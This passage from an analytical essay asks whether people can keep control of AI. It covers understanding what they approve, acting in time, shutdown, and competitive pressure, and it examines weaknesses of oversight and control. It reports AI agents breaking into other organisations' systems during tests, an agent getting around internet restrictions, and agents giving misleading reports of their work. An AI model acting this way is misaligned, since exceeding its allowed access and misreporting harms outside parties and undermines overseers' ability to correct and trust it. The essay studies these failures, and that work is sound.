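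Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, similarly define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A train passenger doesn't control the brakes but does control where she goes. In chess, people no longer choose the best moves, but they still decide the rules, the prizes and whether computers may take part.

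A right to decide matters little if the decisions have no effect. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order its medicines and tells it to keep costs down, and the system starts running down the stock of a rarely needed antidote. To correct this, a manager has to notice the problem before a poisoned patient arrives, and her instruction must change what the system does. She must also be willing to spend the extra money, and the hospital must still have someone in her position.

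People who only steer machines therefore need understanding, speed, authority and an incentive to keep using it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists close equivalents of the first three: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. People need all four at once to correct a mistake. If they had each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would correct only about 66 per cent of mistakes.

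### Can people understand what they approve?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails, which is when preparation matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents.

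An agent may ask its user to approve dozens of steps. After a while, many users stop reading the requests closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". If only one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9 per cent of the time and finishes much sooner. Some experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code must be correct if it passes its tests. Agents can also give misleading reports of what they did.

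Supervision is tiring as well. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, which linked overseeing AI to mental fatigue, more errors and a greater wish to quit. The study relied on the workers' own accounts of fairly new tools, and the consultants' name for the problem, "AI brain fry", makes it sound better established than it is.

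The clearest measurements come from a software company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of proposed code changes as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

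| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

At this company, the number of changes with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, because there were so many more changes. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, so the reviewers were doing more work while covering a shrinking part of the code.

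The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They warn that their measures could miss security holes, breakdowns and code that will be hard to maintain. The findings also come from only one company, which had unlimited access to AI tools and a public target to meet. If the AI reviewers worked well, the company lost very little by using them. Even then, its staff controlled the code only as far as they could trust one AI system to check another.

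Public software projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 collections of code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Changes with traces of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. This gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the changes, so it may reflect certain programmers' habits more than AI use. Review was rarest for a group the study calls "fleet operators". Less than 30 per cent of their changes were reviewed, compared with about half in early 2024, before programmers had AI agents.

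Still, people don't need to understand everything a machine does in order to steer it. Someone who can't design a bridge can ask for one that carries forty-tonne lorries, and engineers can test it by loading it with lorries before it opens. In mathematics, a simple program can check a proof that no person could have found. Checking is much harder when the result takes years to appear, or when the machine's goal was slightly wrong from the start, as with the hospital's system, which would pass every test of whether it had cut costs.

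### Can people act in time?

In 1960, a few months after Licklider's paper, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), was much more pessimistic about working with fast machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argued that although people can in theory criticise a machine, their criticism may come too late to matter. He wrote that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want.

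OpenAI's agents already run about 25 hours per researcher per working day, so a researcher who did nothing else could watch only a third of that activity as it happened. Agents also write much faster than people can read.

People can control a system that acts too fast for them to follow, as they do with aircraft. According to the National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI Infused Systems* (2022), automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, and pilots fly the plane from minute to minute. Ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans from hour to hour, and managers plan maintenance from week to week. Nobody has to approve each engine adjustment because people control the slower decisions that set the engine's limits.

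Supervisors of AI can do much the same. The hospital could forbid its system to let the stock of any antidote fall below ten doses, so that no one would have to catch the mistake in time. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats setting such limits in advance as one of three necessary practices, along with watching agents while they work and reconstructing afterwards what they did. Each has weaknesses. People can set limits only for problems they have thought of, and an investigation afterwards is no help if the damage is permanent.

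Events in 2026 showed how late people can be to notice what machines are doing. According to OpenAI's report, a large group of its agents attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April.

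These agents were far from taking over the world, and their developers did find out what had happened. But it took them a week in one case and up to three months in the other, even though their companies employ some of the leading experts on AI safety. Slower supervision works only if the harm a system can do in the meantime is small or reversible.

### Would an order to stop still work?

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes oversight, which means monitoring what others do, from control, which includes the ability to start, limit or end those actions. A person who watches an AI system on a screen but cannot interrupt it has only oversight.

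Organisations sometimes make people responsible for supervising a machine without giving them the means to control it. These people keep a role, and perhaps a salary, but don't steer the machine. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that such supervisors can become scapegoats, blamed for failures they could not have prevented.

Turing's 1951 suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments is good advice for a single computer in a laboratory, but it is much harder to follow once a society depends on the machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way to provide essential services afterwards. A government might have the legal right to shut down the AI systems that run its power grid, tax office and hospitals, but if no one else could do that work, shutting them down could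 kill more people than leaving them on.

People can do something about this problem. Airlines train pilots to fly by hand, and hospitals keep generators for power cuts. Similarly, a country could keep trained staff and simpler systems ready, or use AI from several suppliers so that it could switch one off. These precautions cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

Turing expected that machines would at some stage take control. He noted that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. This is a reason to think they would become more capable than people, but it doesn't by itself show that they would disobey. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that capability is not the same as power, and that people decide how much power to give machines.

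The incidents of 2026 weaken that reply without refuting it. The agents attacked other companies without permission, so they had more power than their developers had meant to give them. Better security might have prevented the attacks. If so, control would be mostly a matter of careful engineering. But if a system is good at finding ways around restrictions, its power depends partly on its capability. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as merely a new tool, and especially the idea that people can control it without technical breakthroughs.

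### Would anyone keep paying for human control?

Even if people could understand AI systems well enough, act in time and switch them off, they might gradually stop doing so. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilisation if machines became the more competitive choice for almost everything people now do, including work, decisions, art and companionship. This could happen without a sudden advance in AI or any AI system plotting to seize power.

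The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, tax revolts and an army that refuses to fire on them. If machines did the work and guarded government buildings, and taxes on the machines' owners funded the state, citizens would lose most of that leverage. They could still vote, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

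Countries that live on oil revenue give a rough idea of what this might be like. Many of their governments depend little on taxpayers and are not very answerable to them. But Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, has stayed a democracy. This suggests that the outcome would depend a lot on the institutions people set up before they lost their economic importance.

Competition could bring about this loss of influence even if nobody wanted it. Two delivery companies might use the same AI to plan their routes. One has a manager check every important decision, which takes a day, while the other lets the AI act at once. If the AI is usually right, the second company is faster and cheaper, and the first has to drop the checks or lose customers. In the experiments on human-AI teams, giving a human the final say also made the results worse where the AI was better than people,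 so an employer would have a second reason to remove that person.

The software company that doubled its output shows how this can happen on a small scale. Its head of technology wanted more code, not less human control, yet a third of changes went through without human review, and no one had to decide that they should. The company measured output but not how much of the code people had looked at.

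Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out human resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he points out that the feedback in their scenario always makes things worse, as if people would do nothing about their own decline. People have organised, protested and passed laws when a technology threatened them. He expects serious social conflict, perhaps before very advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they think is coming as well as to what has happened.

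Jedlička is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but resistance depends on the same leverage that people would be losing. A drivers' strike works because the goods stop moving, and it would achieve little if the lorries drove themselves. People would therefore have to resist while employers and governments still needed them, but they may see little reason to if the early stages are pleasant and the benefits of AI are easy to see.

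Another objection is that only a minority of people would keep control. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post about the paper, thought power was more likely to end up with a small group of humans, or with AI systems that had plainly gone wrong, than with no one. If a small group did hold power, the claim that "people" will steer the machines would be true only of a few owners and officials. Chin and colleagues likewise stress that control always belongs to someone, so one group can have it while another has lost it.

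Other critics think that faithful AI systems would solve the problem. If everyone had an AI adviser that really served their interests, people could ask which laws and institutions would leave them powerless, and then avoid them. Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that companies and governments will run most AI systems, and a system that faithfully serves a company may not serve the public. People would also need to be able to act on the advice, which competition can prevent. A company that keeps human checks for the good of society still loses customers if its rivals drop them.

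Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about competition. They argue that a badly controlled AI system will make too many mistakes to be worth using, so companies have good commercial reasons to keep control. Events in 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, and in September it said it would pause most other work with its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. These decisions must have been expensive, and they show that a leading developer can still stop its own systems and is sometimes willing to do so.

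But the pauses followed failures that outsiders could see or that the company's own tests had caught. Commercial pressure gives some protection against a model that attacks another company, because such attacks are bad for business. It gives much less protection against AI systems that work well while people understand and decide less each year, since a model that makes good decisions without asking anyone may be very good for business.

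Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed the problem of competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that they coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, which it could carry out alone. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

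The other two proposals matter more for the incentive to keep control, because they would let a company slow down without losing its place to a rival, but they are also much harder to achieve. Within days Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although his own company had delayed a model over safety concerns. A company can pause by itself for a few weeks and expect to catch up, but keeping people in charge for decades, when their checks slow the work and may no longer improve it, would require rules that also bind its competitors.
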